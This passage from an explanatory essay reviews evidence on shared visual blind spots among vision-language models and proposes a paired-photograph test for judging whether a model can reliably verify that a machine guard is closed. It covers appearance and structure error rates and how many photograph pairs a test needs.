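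None of these studies measured shared errors about structure in particular. The nearest evidence is in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), which blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much six VLMs' answer probabilities changed. The pictures that blurring affected least tended to be the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Some of this agreement is harmless, because an object can remain easy to recognise after blurring. But in six examples that Zhang selected, three models all gave wrong answers with over 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant part barely changed their answer probabilities.

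A second VLM given the same photograph is therefore a weaker safeguard than a check that uses different evidence, such as the interlock on the guard.

### People miss things too

A person checking the photographs might also overlook the open guard, particularly after seeing hundreds of closed ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an earlier experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, and 30% when one was present in only 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security staff also miss more targets when they are rare.

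Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other things about as well, but need more evidence before they report one. A human baseline from a test where half of the pictures show hazards may therefore overstate how many hazards people would catch in a job where hazards are rare. A VLM that receives each photograph in a separate request cannot get used to seeing closed guards over a shift, although its training may have led it to expect them.

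On ordinary picture questions, some VLMs do better than people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 20 VLMs on 960 two-option questions. When people read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly, and six models scored higher. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. Many of these involved small details in large images, which people could not enlarge.

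Kang and colleagues also looked for questions that people answered correctly but at least nine of the 11 strongest open and proprietary language-model-based VLMs missed. They found only two among the 518 that people got right. This is good evidence against a large blind spot shared by all VLMs, at least for everyday pictures. But few of the questions involved a conflict between structure and a misleading appearance, which is when a shared blind spot would matter most here.

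### Different perception and artificial pictures

A judge doesn't need to perceive things the way people do if it makes few serious errors. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that image classifiers with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs and not consistently better at handling unfamiliar ones. So making a judge's preferences more human-like might not make it safer. A judge whose weaknesses differ from people's could even be more useful to a human reviewer than one that repeats the reviewer's mistakes.

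This objection is a good reason not to treat low shape bias as a safety problem in itself. But a judge that gets the deciding fact wrong has still made an error, because whether the guard is open does not depend on how anyone perceives it.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) partly answers another objection, that failures on artificial pictures may be irrelevant to real work because few real scenes resemble a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. It used natural medical images of rare anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers. Ten VLMs averaged 73% on typical anatomy and 34% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% and 83%, so the rare cases were not much harder for people with some training. Depending on the model, 41% to 69% of answers about the rare cases described the typical anatomy instead.

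Unusual structure can therefore mislead VLMs in real images as well. However, the medical errors seem to come more from expectations about anatomy than from colour or texture. They also don't show how often a judge would fail on machine guards, which can only be measured with pictures from the work itself.

### A paired test for one deployment

An operator could test whether a judge can be trusted to check the machine guard by using sets of four photographs taken from the same position. Two would show the guard closed, one with a green lamp and one with a red lamp, and two would show it open with the same two colours. The judge would answer "Is the guard closed?" for each photograph separately. "May the machine start?" would be a poor question, because a red lamp is a good reason to wait even if the guard looks shut.

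Each set allows two kinds of comparison. If only the lamp changes, the answer should stay the same, so the appearance error rate is the share of these pairs where it changes. If only the guard changes, the answer should change, so the structure error rate is the share of these pairs where it stays the same. Some simple judges would score as follows:

| How the judge answers | Appearance error rate (%) | Structure error rate (%) |
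|---|---|---|
| From the position of the guard | 0 | 0 |
| From the colour of the lamp | 100 | 100 |
| Always "closed" | 0 | 100 |
| At random | 50 | 50 |

If the operator reported only the first rate, the judge that always answers "closed" would look perfect. The operator should also report the share of open guards that the judge calls closed and the share of closed guards that it calls open, because a judge that consistently mistook each position for the other would score zero on both paired measures. Showing the judge some photographs twice would reveal how often it gives different answers to the same photograph.

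Existing experiments show why the structural half is essential. Vo and colleagues asked five VLMs questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about every original picture but only 25% of those with an altered number of legs. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of such pictures. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the originals, but in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer after the count had changed, a structure error rate of about 95%.

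The pictures need careful checking. For *CounterCount* (2026), people verified that each pair differed only in the intended feature, such as the number of wheels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) rejected 426 of 936 generated pictures, including 62% of those meant to show a particular spatial relation but only 11% of those meant to show a particular colour. Without this check, the structural half of such a test would have contained far more faulty pictures than the appearance half. Photographs of the real guard avoid this problem.

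The test should also include the smallest dangerous gap and the dirt, glare and camera angles that occur on site. The judge should see each photograph with and without the robot's report that the guard is shut, because text can sway its answer. It should be able to answer that the picture is too unclear, and those answers should be counted separately. People should judge the same photographs. The robot's own model should judge them too, to show which errors it shares with the judge.

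The number of pairs limits how rare an error the test can rule out. If a judge makes no errors on $n$ independent pairs, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which gives roughly $p = 3/n$. A perfect score on 60 pairs is therefore compatible with an error rate of 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Near-identical photographs from one afternoon would not count as independent.

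The operator could then use the measured miss rates in the hazard calculation, along with the share of past open-guard incidents in which the lamp was green. The interlock needs a separate test with the guard open, because the photographs cannot show whether it would stop the machine.
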